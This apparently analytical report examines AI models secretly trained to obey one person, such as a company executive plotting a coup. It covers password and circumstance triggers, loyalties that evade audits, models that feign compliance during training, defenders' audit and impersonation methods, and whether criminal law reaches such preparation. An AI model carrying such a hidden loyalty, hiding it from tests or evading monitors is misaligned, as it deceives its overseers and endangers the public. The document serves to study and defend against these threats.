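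Announcing an audit can therefore remove most of its effect. An unannounced audit with an even chance of finding the plotter cuts his chance of eventually succeeding from 71 to 36 percent. If the auditors announce it, he acts at once, with a 63 percent chance of success. A surprise audit would be hard to arrange if the plotter ran the company, because he or his staff would have to grant the auditors access. A government could instead withdraw the suspect systems' access to weapons and communications before telling anyone why.

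Replacing a model also sets a deadline for a plotter, often a public one. *Evaluating Synthetic Cyber Deception Strategies Under Uncertainty via Game Theory Approach* uses the same growth curve for an intruder who gradually learns which machines on a network are real and which are decoys. When the defender rearranges them, the intruder's knowledge falls to zero. A plotter would likewise have to start over if the old model's hidden loyalty did not carry over to the new one, so the weeks before a planned replacement could be unusually dangerous.

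Fear on both sides can shorten the wait further. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) analysed how two opponents' fears might compound, as each worries about what the other fears. A government that suspects a plot has a reason to purge the army quickly, and the plotters, knowing this, have a reason to act first.

### Recognising the principal

Remer knew whose orders overrode all others. A secretly loyal model would find it harder to recognise its principal, because most of what reaches it is text that anyone could have written. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests three ways it might do so. It could wait for a password, ask for information that only the principal should have, or look for hard-to-fake features of his writing or situation. But a password works for anyone who learns it, and another AI model might imitate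 his style.

The order also has to reach enough copies. Forethought describes an insider who places a password in a company's code or in a model's standing instructions. Copies that read the password pass it on to others they work with. This could spread the order quickly, but a monitor might notice the password anywhere it appears.

Banerjee and Aarne note that a trigger that works too easily may go off during the developer's own tests and reveal the plot. They suggest that an attacker could require two signals at once, including one that is unlikely to occur in testing. But each extra requirement makes it more likely that the real order will fail.

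The trigger can be a circumstance instead of a message. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained a model to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit a particular politician, but only when a user already held extreme views. With this kind of trigger, the principal does not need to identify himself, but he cannot choose when the model acts.

Rehearsal is risky for any plotter. After the German conspirators called off their attempt on 15 July 1944, they treated it as a practice run and learned how badly they needed Stauffenberg in Berlin. Five days later, he still had to be both there and at Hitler's headquarters. Someone with a secretly loyal model could test a private copy, but it would not be connected to the army's monitors, communications and weapons. A test on the real system would leave records. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal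 AIs* points out that an attacker will usually want some way to check that the model is loyal, and that defenders might find the same method.

Defenders can also impersonate the principal. Simply claiming to be him and asking for something harmful probably won't work, because a competent plotter would have trained the model to ignore such attempts. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests changing what the model believes, for example by training it on invented documents or editing its written reasoning, until it believes it is talking to him. Defenders can try this thousands of times on isolated copies, whereas the principal may get only one chance to give the real order. If he makes the model suspicious enough to resist impostors, it may also reject his own orders, particularly if he sends them from an unfamiliar place during a crisis.

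Impersonation is much less useful against a long random password, which defenders have almost no chance of guessing. For that case, Forethought proposes an experiment in which defenders train several passwords of their own into the model, along with a master password that overrides them all. They would then include the master password in the model's instructions whenever the model was in use, hoping it would also override the plotter's password.

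A model that is loyal all the time might decide for itself when to act. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that such a model would behave well for a long time and act only once it had enough leverage. By then its principal may no longer want what he wanted when he had it trained. The model would have to decide whether to serve his old wishes or his new ones, and if it chose the old ones, he might be unable to call off the coup.

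## Would hidden control decay or be exposed before it is used?

A plotter who has chosen his moment still has to reach it. While he waits, an accomplice may talk, a developer may retrain the model, or an auditor may find something. A sceptic can combine these dangers into an argument that hidden control will seldom last until activation. It has four premises:

- Secrets leak.
- The people, programs and models that a plotter relies on stop serving him.
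- Defenders get better at finding hidden control.
- Delay gives each of these more time to work.

Historical cases give mixed support to the idea that hidden control decays or is exposed before it is used. Syria's Military Committee lost most of its commands while it waited, but Hanahoe, with a president's protection, survived an investigation and grew stronger. Both were networks of people, and the idea may apply less well to a plot that relies mainly on AI.

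### Do secrets leak?

Machiavelli warned in *Discourses of Niccolo Machiavelli*, written early in the sixteenth century, that many people conspire against rulers but very few succeed. He wrote that rulers find out either because someone tells them or because someone guesses. A plotter may have one or two friends who would die for him, but Machiavelli thought discovery was unavoidable once more than three or four people knew. In his example of guessing, a conspirator against the emperor Nero made his will, ordered bandages and had a servant sharpen an old dagger. The servant worked out why and reported him.

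To avoid exposure, Machiavelli advised conspirators to tell accomplices only at the moment of acting. In one of his examples, a man who wanted to overthrow the tyrant of Epirus invited friends and relatives to his house, had his slaves lock the doors, and told his guests to attack at once or be handed over to the tyrant. They attacked and won. A network that needs years to place its members can't do this. Machiavelli knew of one large plot, against the Medici family in Florence, that stayed secret until the conspirators struck, but he regarded such cases as miraculous.

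Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned the idea that secrets leak into a mathematical model. He wanted to show that enormous hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, would soon come to light. In his model, each of N people who know a secret has the same small probability p of giving it away in any year, deliberately or by accident, and one leak is enough to expose it. The probability that all N stay silent for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a constant yearly rate, which makes the probability of exposure within t years:

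L(t) = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated p from three scandals, assuming each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. The lowest estimate, about 4 in a million per person per year, comes from PRISM, a surveillance programme that the US National Security Agency (NSA) kept secret for six years when the agency had 30,000 staff. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, gives nearly the same figure. A scandal over unreliable forensic evidence at the FBI, for which he counted 500 staff, gives an estimate 60 times higher than PRISM's.

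| People who know | Exposure within five years, lowest p | Exposure within five years, highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |

Grimes's model therefore suggests that a hoax that needs half a million people is likely to be exposed, but a plot that needs ten is not. Even 1,000 people would probably keep the secret for five years at the lowest leak rate.

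Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes's estimates of p are unreliable, partly because Grimes used only conspiracies that came to light. Including those that are still secret would lower p, but nobody can count them. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted an institution's whole staff, when far fewer people knew the secret. Grimes did this deliberately to be generous to the conspirators, and correcting it would raise p. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 employees had known about PRISM, p would be a hundred times higher, and a group of ten would have about a 2 percent chance of exposure within five years. The two biases work in opposite directions and nobody knows the size of either, so the true leak rate could be higher or lower than Grimes's lowest estimate.

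*Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, by a reader of the journal, nmrqip (2016), identifies a mistake in the part of Grimes's paper where conspirators die or leave. In some of the paper's curves, the probability that a secret has already come out falls over time, which is impossible. Grimes accepted the point. The mistake doesn't affect the formula above, which assumes a constant number of people. Another reader objected that three cases, one of them very different from the others, are too few to give a general value of p.

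Of Hagen's criticisms, the most useful for thinking about AI comes from the philosopher M Dentith, who noticed that none of the three people who exposed the scandals had been conspirators. Edward Snowden discovered what the NSA was doing. Peter Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service and went to the press after his managers dismissed his concerns. Frederic Whitehurst reported misconduct by others in the FBI laboratory where he worked. Hagen adds that all three were still insiders. Uninvolved colleagues, as well as accomplices, could therefore expose a plot.

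An AI company that automates its research needs fewer of both. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) gives a corrected formula that adds up the risk of exposure as the number of people changes. Suppose 1,000 employees are close enough to a plot to notice it and each has the highest leak rate. If they all stay, the chance of exposure within five years is 66 percent. If AI agents steadily replace them, so that their number halves every year, the chance falls to about 28 percent and hardly rises afterwards. Former employees still remember what they saw, so a plotter would do better to start after most employees have left.

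The AI agents might report the executive too, but if he controls the model, he can first try the request on an isolated copy and delete the copy if it refuses. Testing a human accomplice is extremely dangerous because, as Machiavelli observed, a plotter can learn whether a man will keep such a secret only by trusting him with it. The executive faces more danger from the record of the attempt, since people usually give instructions to AI agents in writing. Machiavelli told conspirators never to put anything in writing, citing Plautianus, a Roman commander who was convicted by his own handwritten order to kill the emperor.

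A leak exposes a plot only if it reaches someone able to act on it. If an employee discovers a secret loyalty and reports it to the executive responsible for it, the secret has leaked but the plot is not endangered. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. Many plots also need to stay secret only until the conspirators have what they want.

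The sceptic's first premise is therefore sound for a large network of officers but weak for a few executives whose staff are mostly AI agents.

### What counts of failed plots leave out

Records of actual coups cover many more cases than the three scandals. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never reached an attempt. At face value, the authorities stopped about a quarter of plots in advance, and slightly more than half of the rest succeeded.

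That would be a poor result for the sceptic, but the data can't settle the matter. The Cline Center defines the third group as thwarted conspiracies, which leaves out plots that nobody discovered and whose members gave up. If there were 500 of these, the share that the authorities stopped would fall from 24 to 17 percent. Governments also invent plots. If half of the 281 were invented, the share would be 14 percent. But governments may also have broken up plots without telling anyone, for instance by retiring a few officers. Adding 500 of those to the original figures would raise the share to 47 percent.

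The number of known conspiracies also depends on how hard researchers look. An earlier version of the Cline Center data, which ended in 2023, had 443 successful coups and 205 conspiracies. The count of successful coups has since grown by 7 percent and the count of conspiracies by 37 percent. Some of the additions are new events, but evidence of an old conspiracy may also turn up decades later, while a successful coup is hard to overlook.

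Powell and Thyne avoid these problems by excluding such plots. Neither dataset can therefore provide a reliable base rate for how often plots survive until activation. Both also cover only plots by people, most of whom needed other people's help, so they give no direct evidence about loyalties in AI models.

### Would a loyalty survive retraining?

An AI's hidden loyalty may disappear even if nobody finds it. If it passes from one generation of models to the next with probability r, and each transfer is independent, it survives n generations with probability rⁿ, so a small difference in r can greatly change its chance of surviving many generations.

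| Kept per generation | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Nobody knows the real value of r. Some hidden behaviours have survived safety training in experiments, but one round of safety training is a much weaker test than replacing the whole model ten times.

Uncertainty about r favours the plotter slightly. Suppose half of all loyalties have a retention of 0.99 and half have 0.80. A loyalty picked at random then has a 51 percent chance of lasting ten generations, compared with about one in three if every loyalty had the average retention of just under 0.90. The chance is higher because the fragile loyalties die out early and most of the survivors are the durable kind. For the same reason, a loyalty that has already lasted several generations is more likely than a new one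 to survive the next.

A developer can remove a hidden loyalty by accident. If a plotter tampers with a model nine months into a year of training, the last three months may undo his work. He could wait until the end, but companies keep training models after they release them. To survive this, the loyalty must make the model resist change, perhaps by behaving during training as though the loyalty had gone. That also makes the model harder for the plotter to correct. And if the model resists ordinary training as well, engineers who don't suspect a plot may investigate why it isn't learning.

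Hidden control can also pass to someone else while the model's loyalty survives. According to *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, the principal may be a role rather than a particular person. During training, "obey Mr Smith" and "obey the chief executive" may call for the same behaviour. If the board dismisses Smith, a model that learned the second version will transfer its loyalty to his successor, who may not know about it.

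A planted loyalty may also change behaviour that the plotter never meant to change. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, some of the models also began endorsing violence and saying that AIs should enslave humans. A loyalty with side effects like these would soon attract attention. But researchers who trained narrow loyalties into models have seen few such side effects, so a plotter with a limited aim might avoid them.

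### The plotter's own alignment problem

The plotter also faces the problem of alignment, which is getting a model to have the goals its developer intends. AI systems that appear loyal to him may act against him once he hands them power, and he can't ask most of the company's experts for help.

If alignment is very difficult, a sensible plotter may not try to build secret loyalties into AI. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* reports a further argument from Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*. He argues that preventing secret loyalties may also reduce the danger of AI seizing power for itself, because fewer plotters would hand power to systems they had misjudged.

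The deterrent depends on how much a plotter has to lose. Suppose he believes there is a 90 percent chance that the AI will betray him, and that betrayal would leave him with nothing. By a simple expected-value calculation, he should go ahead only if absolute power is worth more than ten times as much to him as his present life. A rich and respected chief executive may not value power that highly, but one who expects to lose his company or go to prison might. Some people may also go ahead because they overestimate their chances.

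This obstacle also shrinks as alignment research succeeds. A plotter could use the same methods that reliably make a model follow the law to make it follow him instead. A sceptic who assumes that developers will become good at controlling models' goals can't also assume that a plotter inside one of those companies will remain bad at it.

### Faster patching

Access through ordinary software decays differently, because engineers find and repair the flaws it depends on. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes a RAND study of a private collection of exploits, which are methods of attacking software through its flaws. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years before the flaws became public. If the risk of discovery is the same every year, about 48 percent of such flaws would last at least five years. The collection was small and may not have been typical, and the study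 dates from 2017, before AI could search for flaws on a large scale.

Defenders now work much faster. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said in the same article that AI was helping companies find ten times more vulnerabilities. If every flaw were found ten times as fast, the average life of a flaw would fall from 6.9 years to about eight months, and fewer than one in a thousand would last five years. That is probably too optimistic, because a carefully hidden flaw should be harder to find than an ordinary mistake.

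Faster patching has also caused problems. Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that AI helped find sweeping vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and that the urgent repairs led to some outages. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said some systems did not come back up as expected after this patching, and he connected this with an outage on a classified NSA network. The government found no sign that the outages that month were linked or that an attacker had caused them.

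A security executive told The Straits Times that emergency patches often reach core systems within hours and without full testing. A model secretly loyal to a plotter could insert a new flaw while helping to write such a patch. The patch could then give the plotter new access even as it removed his old access.

Repair teams also have to choose what to fix first. Of 100,000 flaws that became public in 2026, attackers were known to have used 1,363. It makes sense to start with those, but they would not include a flaw that a plotter was keeping in reserve, even if someone had found and reported it. An intruder with a working password, like the Volt Typhoon hackers, may also keep his access after engineers repair the flaw that first let him in.

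Patching strongly supports the sceptic's second premise when a plotter relies on a single old flaw, but supports it less when he has several kinds of access or can create more.

### Are secret loyalties easier to counter than accidents?

The sceptic's third premise is that defenders improve. Defenders have five advantages against a secret loyalty that they lack against a model that acquired a bad goal by accident.

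Defenders who know how someone might plant a secret loyalty can plant one in their own test models, study the traces it leaves, and look for the same traces in other models. Accidental misalignment has no attacker whose method they could copy. But knowing one method may not help against another, and the attacker can adapt. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* notes that the attacker might also prepare the attack on computers outside the company.

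A plotter who uses AI agents to do the technical work must tell them what he wants in ordinary language and fairly specific terms. Defenders could therefore monitor what a few powerful people ask for, which is much easier than understanding everything the agents do. Monitoring fails if he controls the logs or does the work on a private system. He might also disguise his request as safety research, because researchers deliberately build models with secret loyalties to test their auditing tools, and their instructions would look much like his.

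Government officials could give the same task to three models from different developers and investigate any differences in their answers. Someone who has compromised one company's model has probably not compromised its competitors', whereas accidental misalignment might affect all three because developers use similar training methods. If a plotter has an independent 5 percent chance of compromising each model, the chance of compromising at least two is 0.7 percent.

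But a dormant loyalty may cause no disagreement between the models until it is activated. In that case, comparing them would be more useful for stopping an unlawful order on the day than for finding the plot years earlier. The risks are also not independent if one intelligence service can break into all three companies, or if the companies train their models on the same tampered data.

Catching and punishing the person who planted a hidden loyalty can prevent another attempt. If investigators trace the loyalty to a researcher, he is unlikely to get a second chance, but if it arose by accident, the next training run may go wrong for the same reason. Investigators also have to identify the right person. A model's loyalty to a famous executive could be accidental, or a rival might have planted it to discredit him. They may be unable to punish foreign intelligence officers, and a chief executive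 who controls the investigation can protect himself.

The list of likely principals is short: people at AI companies, government officials and others with access to the supply chain. Auditors can impersonate each of them, and *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests also looking inside the model for unusual signs of deference to that person. But a competent attacker would have prepared the model for the obvious tests. A list of names also doesn't help if the model obeys anyone who has the password, because such a model may not be loyal to any particular person.

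All five advantages weaken if one developer is far ahead. Outsiders may not know how its models work well enough to rehearse an attack on them, and the company's leaders control the messages that outsiders would need to read. Other companies' models may be too weak to check its answers, because officials will expect some disagreement and tend to trust the better model. Auditors can still ask about likely principals, but a more capable model may recognise their tests. Even if they find a loyalty, a government that depends on the company may hesitate to punish its chief executive. The sceptic's argument requires defenders to improve faster than the particular company that might deceive them, which general progress in auditing does not guarantee.

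### Does delay favour the defenders?

The one lasting benefit of waiting for defenders is that a company can re-examine its old models and training data with better tools, if it has kept them. A hidden loyalty that every test missed in 2026 might be easy to find in 2029, and the old records could show who planted it. To prevent this, the plotter would have to destroy or alter those records, which might arouse suspicion.

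He can also reduce the delay by starting later. If he expects AI agents to take over most research soon, he has little reason to plant a loyalty now and hope that it survives. He can wait until the agents can do the work and few colleagues are left to notice. The loyalty might then have to survive undetected for months rather than years.

Rapid progress also makes a hidden loyalty less likely to survive each year of waiting. A loyalty with a 90 percent chance of passing to each new generation of models has a 35 percent chance of lasting ten generations. Ten generations take five years if a new one arrives every six months, but only 20 months if one arrives every two months. In the simple timing model, decay would have the same effect as a higher risk of exposure, so the plotter would act sooner and be less likely to succeed.

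### When the sceptic is right

Human networks come closest to meeting the sceptic's conditions. They need many members, take years to put them in place, and operate near colleagues who lose promotions to them. An AI plot would be similarly fragile if the company still had a large human research staff, if retraining often removed hidden loyalties, and if several developers had models good enough to check one another. Someone outside the plotter's control would also need access to the records and the authority to act on them.

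Leaks and decay together can greatly reduce a plotter's chance of keeping hidden control. Suppose he waits five years while the company goes through ten generations of models. If 1,000 people are close enough to notice the plot, each with Grimes's highest leak rate, and the loyalty's retention is 0.9 per generation, his control has a 12 percent chance of staying secret and intact. If only ten people are close enough and retention is 0.99, the chance is 89 percent. Both figures leave out audits and assume that leaks and decay are independent.

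A company could move from the first situation towards the second without anyone planning a coup, just by replacing most of its researchers with AI agents and letting those agents pass on a model's dispositions more reliably. Audits, which the calculation leaves out, would be least able to compensate for this if the company also pulled far ahead of its competitors.

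## When hidden preparation becomes a crime

Police who discover a plot early can arrest the plotter only if he has already committed a crime. Criminal law mostly punishes people for causing harm or coming close to it, and someone building latent control may do neither for years.

Suppose the head of an AI company, working alone, orders AI agents to make all its future models loyal to him. The agents obey, and he does nothing more for two years. Then an auditor finds his instructions. Whether he has committed a crime depends on the country, on what he meant to do with the models, and on whether any other human was involved.

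### Attempt

Criminal law generally punishes attempts but not mere preparation, and it has two main ways of separating them. The older is the proximity test of the common law (law that judges develop case by case), which is based on how close the defendant came to completing the crime.

In *People v. Rizzo* (1927), the New York Court of Appeals overturned Rizzo's conviction for attempted robbery, although the judges had no doubt that he and three other men intended to commit one. The four men, two of them armed, had driven around the city looking for an employee who was carrying a payroll of about $1,200, but police arrested them before they found him. The court held that an act was an attempt only if the crime would in all reasonable probability have followed without timely interference, and the men had not yet found the person they planned to rob.

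New York still uses this test. In *People v. Lendof-Gonzalez* (2020), a man in jail offered the inmate in the next cell a house in return for killing his wife and mother-in-law. He supplied an address, a map, a detailed plan and a fake suicide note. The other inmate only pretended to agree, and told the jail authorities. The New York Court of Appeals found overwhelming evidence of intent but ruled out attempted murder, because neither man had done anything beyond talking and planning.

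On the day he gives his order, the executive is further from his goal than either of these defendants, since no army yet uses his models. Once an army installs them, he is much closer, even if he has done nothing more, because one message from him could start a coup. A prosecutor might compare him to a man in an earlier New York case who was guilty of attempted murder because police found him outside his intended victim's home with a loaded shotgun and a to-do list. But that man was evidently about to act, whereas the executive might wait another ten years. A court applying the proximity test would probably not convict him until he began to send that message, when it could be too late to stop him.

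The newer approach comes from the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt*, part of a model law that many American states have drawn on. Under it, courts look at what the defendant has already done instead of how much remains. He is guilty if he takes a "substantial step" toward a crime he plans to commit, provided the step strongly corroborates his criminal purpose. Possessing materials specially designed for the crime can be enough, and so can searching for a victim, which means Rizzo would probably have lost. According to the treatise chapter *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, the drafters meant to broaden liability because they thought such a person dangerous enough to justify intervention before the crime was close.

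A model secretly trained to obey one executive could count as material specially designed for a crime. If his instructions mention taking over the government, a prosecutor would have a reasonable case. If they don't, he can say he wanted to protect the company from saboteurs or rivals, and the model's loyalty would no longer strongly corroborate a plan to seize the state. If he really had not decided how to use the model, the training was not a step towards a planned crime.

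The two years of inactivity would not help him, because the Model Penal Code excuses a defendant who completely and voluntarily gives up his purpose, but not one who postpones the crime until a better moment. The seriousness of a coup would also count against him. Another chapter of the same treatise, *§ 27.06 Actus Reus of Criminal Attempts*, explains that the more serious the threatened crime, the earlier the law may intervene.

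These rules are mostly state law. US federal law has no general offence of attempt, and the federal statute on rebellion and insurrection does not mention attempts. Federal prosecutors would have to show that the executive was attempting some other crime for which Congress has made attempts punishable, such as kidnapping a member of Congress.

### Conspiracy

A conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime. Under the general federal conspiracy statute, and in New York, at least one of them must also do something to advance the plan. This overt act can be minor. In *People v. Lendof-Gonzalez*, the New York Court of Appeals cited the case of a prisoner who agreed to pay a supposed accomplice to kill a rival. The prisoner's overt acts included giving the supposed accomplice a telephone number. The court explained that an overt act helps to prove that the agreement exists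 and that it has become a real threat. An attempt, by contrast, requires acts that bring the crime close to completion.

Conspiracy law can apply so early because it treats the agreement itself as dangerous. People who have agreed to commit a crime can divide the work and keep going when one of them has doubts. If Egypt's first five Free Officers had agreed in 1949 to overthrow the king by force, and one of them had then rented a room for their meetings, all five would have been guilty of conspiracy under rules like these, three years before the coup.

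The executive has made no agreement with another person. Federal conspiracy law requires two or more "persons", a term that covers companies but not software. It would also be hard to argue that he conspired with his own company. In *United States v. Stevens* (1990), a federal appeals court held that a man could not conspire with a company he owned, because he was the only human acting for it. New York law is more flexible and allows a conviction even if the defendant's only partner was an informant pretending to agree, but the informant is still a person.

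A plotter who replaces his accomplices with AI agents therefore also avoids a charge of conspiracy. He could still be charged if even one human helper knew the plan, but not if his only human helpers were employees he had misled about his purpose, like those in the AI Futures Project scenario.

Legislators could close this gap by making it a crime to instruct an AI system to help seize power. AI agents supply much of what makes a group dangerous, including extra labour and the ability to continue without encouragement. But an agreement with another person is evidence that someone is serious, because revealing the plan is risky. A request to an AI agent is weaker evidence, since typing one takes almost no effort and people do it out of curiosity, as a joke or to test the model's safety. A sensible law would have to require both that the agent did some of the work and that the person intended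 the result.

### The requirement of force

Seditious conspiracy is the federal charge that best fits a coup plot, and it carries up to twenty years in prison. It applies when two or more people conspire to overthrow the government by force, to oppose its authority by force, or to use force to hinder the execution of a law. The statute does not require an overt act.

The executive could not be guilty of it because he acted alone. If he had a partner, prosecutors would still have to prove that the two planned to use force. A plan to surround the White House with combat robots would meet that requirement, even if the plotters hoped nobody would resist. A plan to have an AI adviser persuade officers that a coup had already succeeded is harder to classify, because deception is not force. The charge would depend on what the plotters intended to do while the officers stood aside.

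Prosecutors had much more familiar evidence against the Oath Keepers, an extremist group whose members joined the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The group had stocked firearms at a hotel outside Washington and exchanged encrypted messages about using violence to stop Congress from certifying the presidential election, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge dismisses Jan. 6 seditious conspiracy charges against Oath Keepers* (2026). The group never called on the man guarding the guns to use them. About ten members in military gear entered the building, and some tried to push past police near the Senate chamber. A jury convicted the group's founder, Stewart Rhodes, who received an 18-year sentence.

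None of these convictions survives. President Trump commuted the group's prison sentences on his first day back in office. In April 2026 the Justice Department asked an appeals court to throw out the convictions, as Kunzelman and Richer (2026) reported in *DOJ moves to erase seditious conspiracy convictions of Oath Keepers, Proud Boys*. The court did so in May, and on 4 August Judge Amit Mehta reluctantly dismissed the charges. He noted that the government had not claimed the charges were legally flawed or the evidence too weak. Rhodes's lawyer called the offence a "thought crime". The case shows that a seditious conspiracy conviction may last only as long as the government wants it to, so a plotter who gains power, or whose ally does, may have little to fear from this law.

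### Germany and Britain punish preparation itself

Section 83 of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime to prepare a specific act of high treason, which means using force or the threat of force to destroy the state or change its constitutional order. Preparing treason against the federal government usually carries one to ten years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to show that the act was imminent or that the defendant worked with anyone else.

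German prosecutors have used this offence against a group around Heinrich XIII Prinz Reuß, a property developer. According to CeMAS's *Patriotische Union (Gruppe Reuß)*, part of a database on right-wing terrorism, the group's members believed that a "deep state" ruled Germany and that a nonexistent secret alliance would soon free the country. The indictment alleges that from August 2021 they planned to enter the parliament building with an armed group and arrest legislators, after which Reuß would become head of state. Under the alleged plan, a former army officer would lead the group's "military arm".

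Police searched about 300 properties on 7 December 2022 and arrested 25 people. Investigators had found the group because its members had contacted a man who was already being watched. The indictment lists half a million euros, around 380 firearms and at least 148,000 pieces of ammunition. Courts in Stuttgart, Munich and Frankfurt have been trying 26 defendants since spring 2024, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Der Reichsbürger-Prozess* (2026). On 1 December 2026, nearly four years after the raids, CeMAS still listed the case as being at the charges stage, even though investigators had the alleged plotters' large collection of weapons as evidence.

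Section 83 would fit the case of the lone executive better than attempt or conspiracy does. If his instructions described a plan to take power with armed robots, he could be guilty as soon as he began work on it. But the section requires a "specific" plan, so preparing a general ability to seize power is not enough. An executive who had not chosen a target, a method or even a rough occasion would have a strong defence, and latent control is most useful to a plotter because he can leave those choices open.

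Section 18 of Britain's National Security Act 2023 also applies to a person acting alone and carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. It covers preparing for certain other acts, including spying, sabotage, and serious violence connected with a foreign power. The Act's sabotage offence defines damage broadly, to include interfering with a computer system or making it less reliable. A hacker working for a foreign government who planted a flaw in a British power company's software could therefore commit a crime long before any blackout.

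The Act probably would not cover the executive unless he was working for another country or meant to benefit one. Parliament wrote it mainly to deal with hostile states, so it fits foreign hackers who gain access to systems in advance for later use, but it largely fails to cover a domestic plotter who wants power for himself.

### The programmer who planted a kill switch

Computer crime law does not require a political motive, a partner or any plan to use force. Davis Lu, a software developer at the American power management company Eaton, planted malicious code in its systems after a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities. Some of the code crashed servers in August 2019. Another part, a kill switch, would lock out other users if the company disabled his account. He named the switch "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the directory that listed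 employees' accounts. When Eaton suspended him on 9 September 2019, the switch activated and affected thousands of users around the world. A jury convicted him in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, and he received a four-year prison sentence that August.

Lu's kill switch was a hidden backdoor set to activate if he lost his job. But the jury convicted him after it had activated and caused obvious damage. If a colleague had found it a week before it activated, prosecutors would have had a harder case. They could have charged an attempt, or argued that the code had already impaired the integrity of Eaton's systems, which the statute counts as damage.

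They would also have had to prove that Lu had no authorisation for the damage. That was easy to show against an employee who sabotaged his employer, but the head of an AI company has wide authority over how it trains its models and could argue that he authorised the loyalty himself. The argument gets weaker once a customer installs the model, because the customer has not authorised the loyalty. If the company assured an army that a model had no hidden behaviour, and its head knew otherwise, ordinary fraud might be the easiest charge to prove. Prosecutors would need to show that he lied to make a sale, but not what he planned to do with the army.

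A long wait could protect him from some of these charges. Prosecutors must bring most federal charges within five years of the crime. If he planted the loyalty, did nothing further and sold no more copies, the time limit for charging him with planting it might expire while the loyalty still worked.

### Bolsonaro's conviction and a dissent

Judges who agree about the facts can still disagree about when preparation ends. On 11 September 2025, a panel of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court voted four to one to convict former president Jair Bolsonaro of offences including an attempted coup, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. Bolsonaro had lost the October 2022 election, and prosecutors said he discussed a draft decree to overturn the result with the heads of the armed forces. The army and air force commanders refused to support it. On 8 January 2023, a week after his successor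 took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed the presidential palace, Congress and the Supreme Court.

Brazilian law makes it a crime to try to depose a legitimate government by violence or serious threat. The crime doesn't require success, which matters because someone who succeeds is unlikely to face trial. But judges must still decide when the attempt began.

Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who led the majority, treated events from 2021 onwards as one continuous effort, in which the public attacks on the voting system, the draft decree, the approach to the commanders and the riot were all part of carrying out the coup. Justice Luiz Fux considered them separately. He held that the court had no jurisdiction, and that in any case Bolsonaro had not gone beyond thinking about a coup and preparing for it. Nobody had issued the decree, and Fux found no proof that Bolsonaro had directed the rioters.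 Fux still voted to convict two of Bolsonaro's associates of trying to abolish the democratic order, so he did not think a coup had to nearly succeed to be a crime.

The meeting with the commanders is the hardest part to classify. Like the inmate in the New York jail, the commanders were asked to do something they would not do. On the reasoning in *People v. Lendof-Gonzalez*, the request alone would not be an attempt. But a president who presents a decree to the heads of his armed forces has already done most of his part, and if they had agreed, the rest could have followed within hours. An executive whose AI models were already running an army's weapons would not need to ask anyone, so there might be no such meeting for judges to assess.

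### Punishing people who prepared nothing

Turkey's experience after the 2016 coup attempt is a warning about the obvious remedy, which is to punish people earlier. Courts there convicted more than 125,000 people, according to Kaplankaya, a former Turkish diplomat and a critic of the prosecutions, in *Targeting a Social Group Through Mass Convictions in Turkey*. The usual charge was membership of an armed terrorist organisation, which doesn't require a defendant to have done anything violent.

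Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a former teacher, was one of those convicted. The main evidence against him was his alleged use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app popular within the Gülen movement. In September 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that his conviction had violated Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids punishment without law (European Court of Human Rights, *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences*, 2023).

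The European Court of Human Rights accepted that ByLock was not an ordinary application and that using it could suggest some connection with the movement. But to convict someone of membership, Turkish law required proof that they knew the organisation meant to use violence, wanted it to succeed, and had a lasting and active link with it. The Turkish courts treated the use of ByLock as proof of all this, whatever the messages said and whoever received them, which made it nearly impossible for Yalçınkaya to clear himself. Turkey's highest appeal court had accepted that people in the lowest two of the movement's seven layers did not necessarily know its aims.

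In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found the same violation in 239 more applications, with thousands still waiting, according to its *Judgment concerning Türkiye* (2025). It decided another 2,420 that December, Kaplankaya reports.

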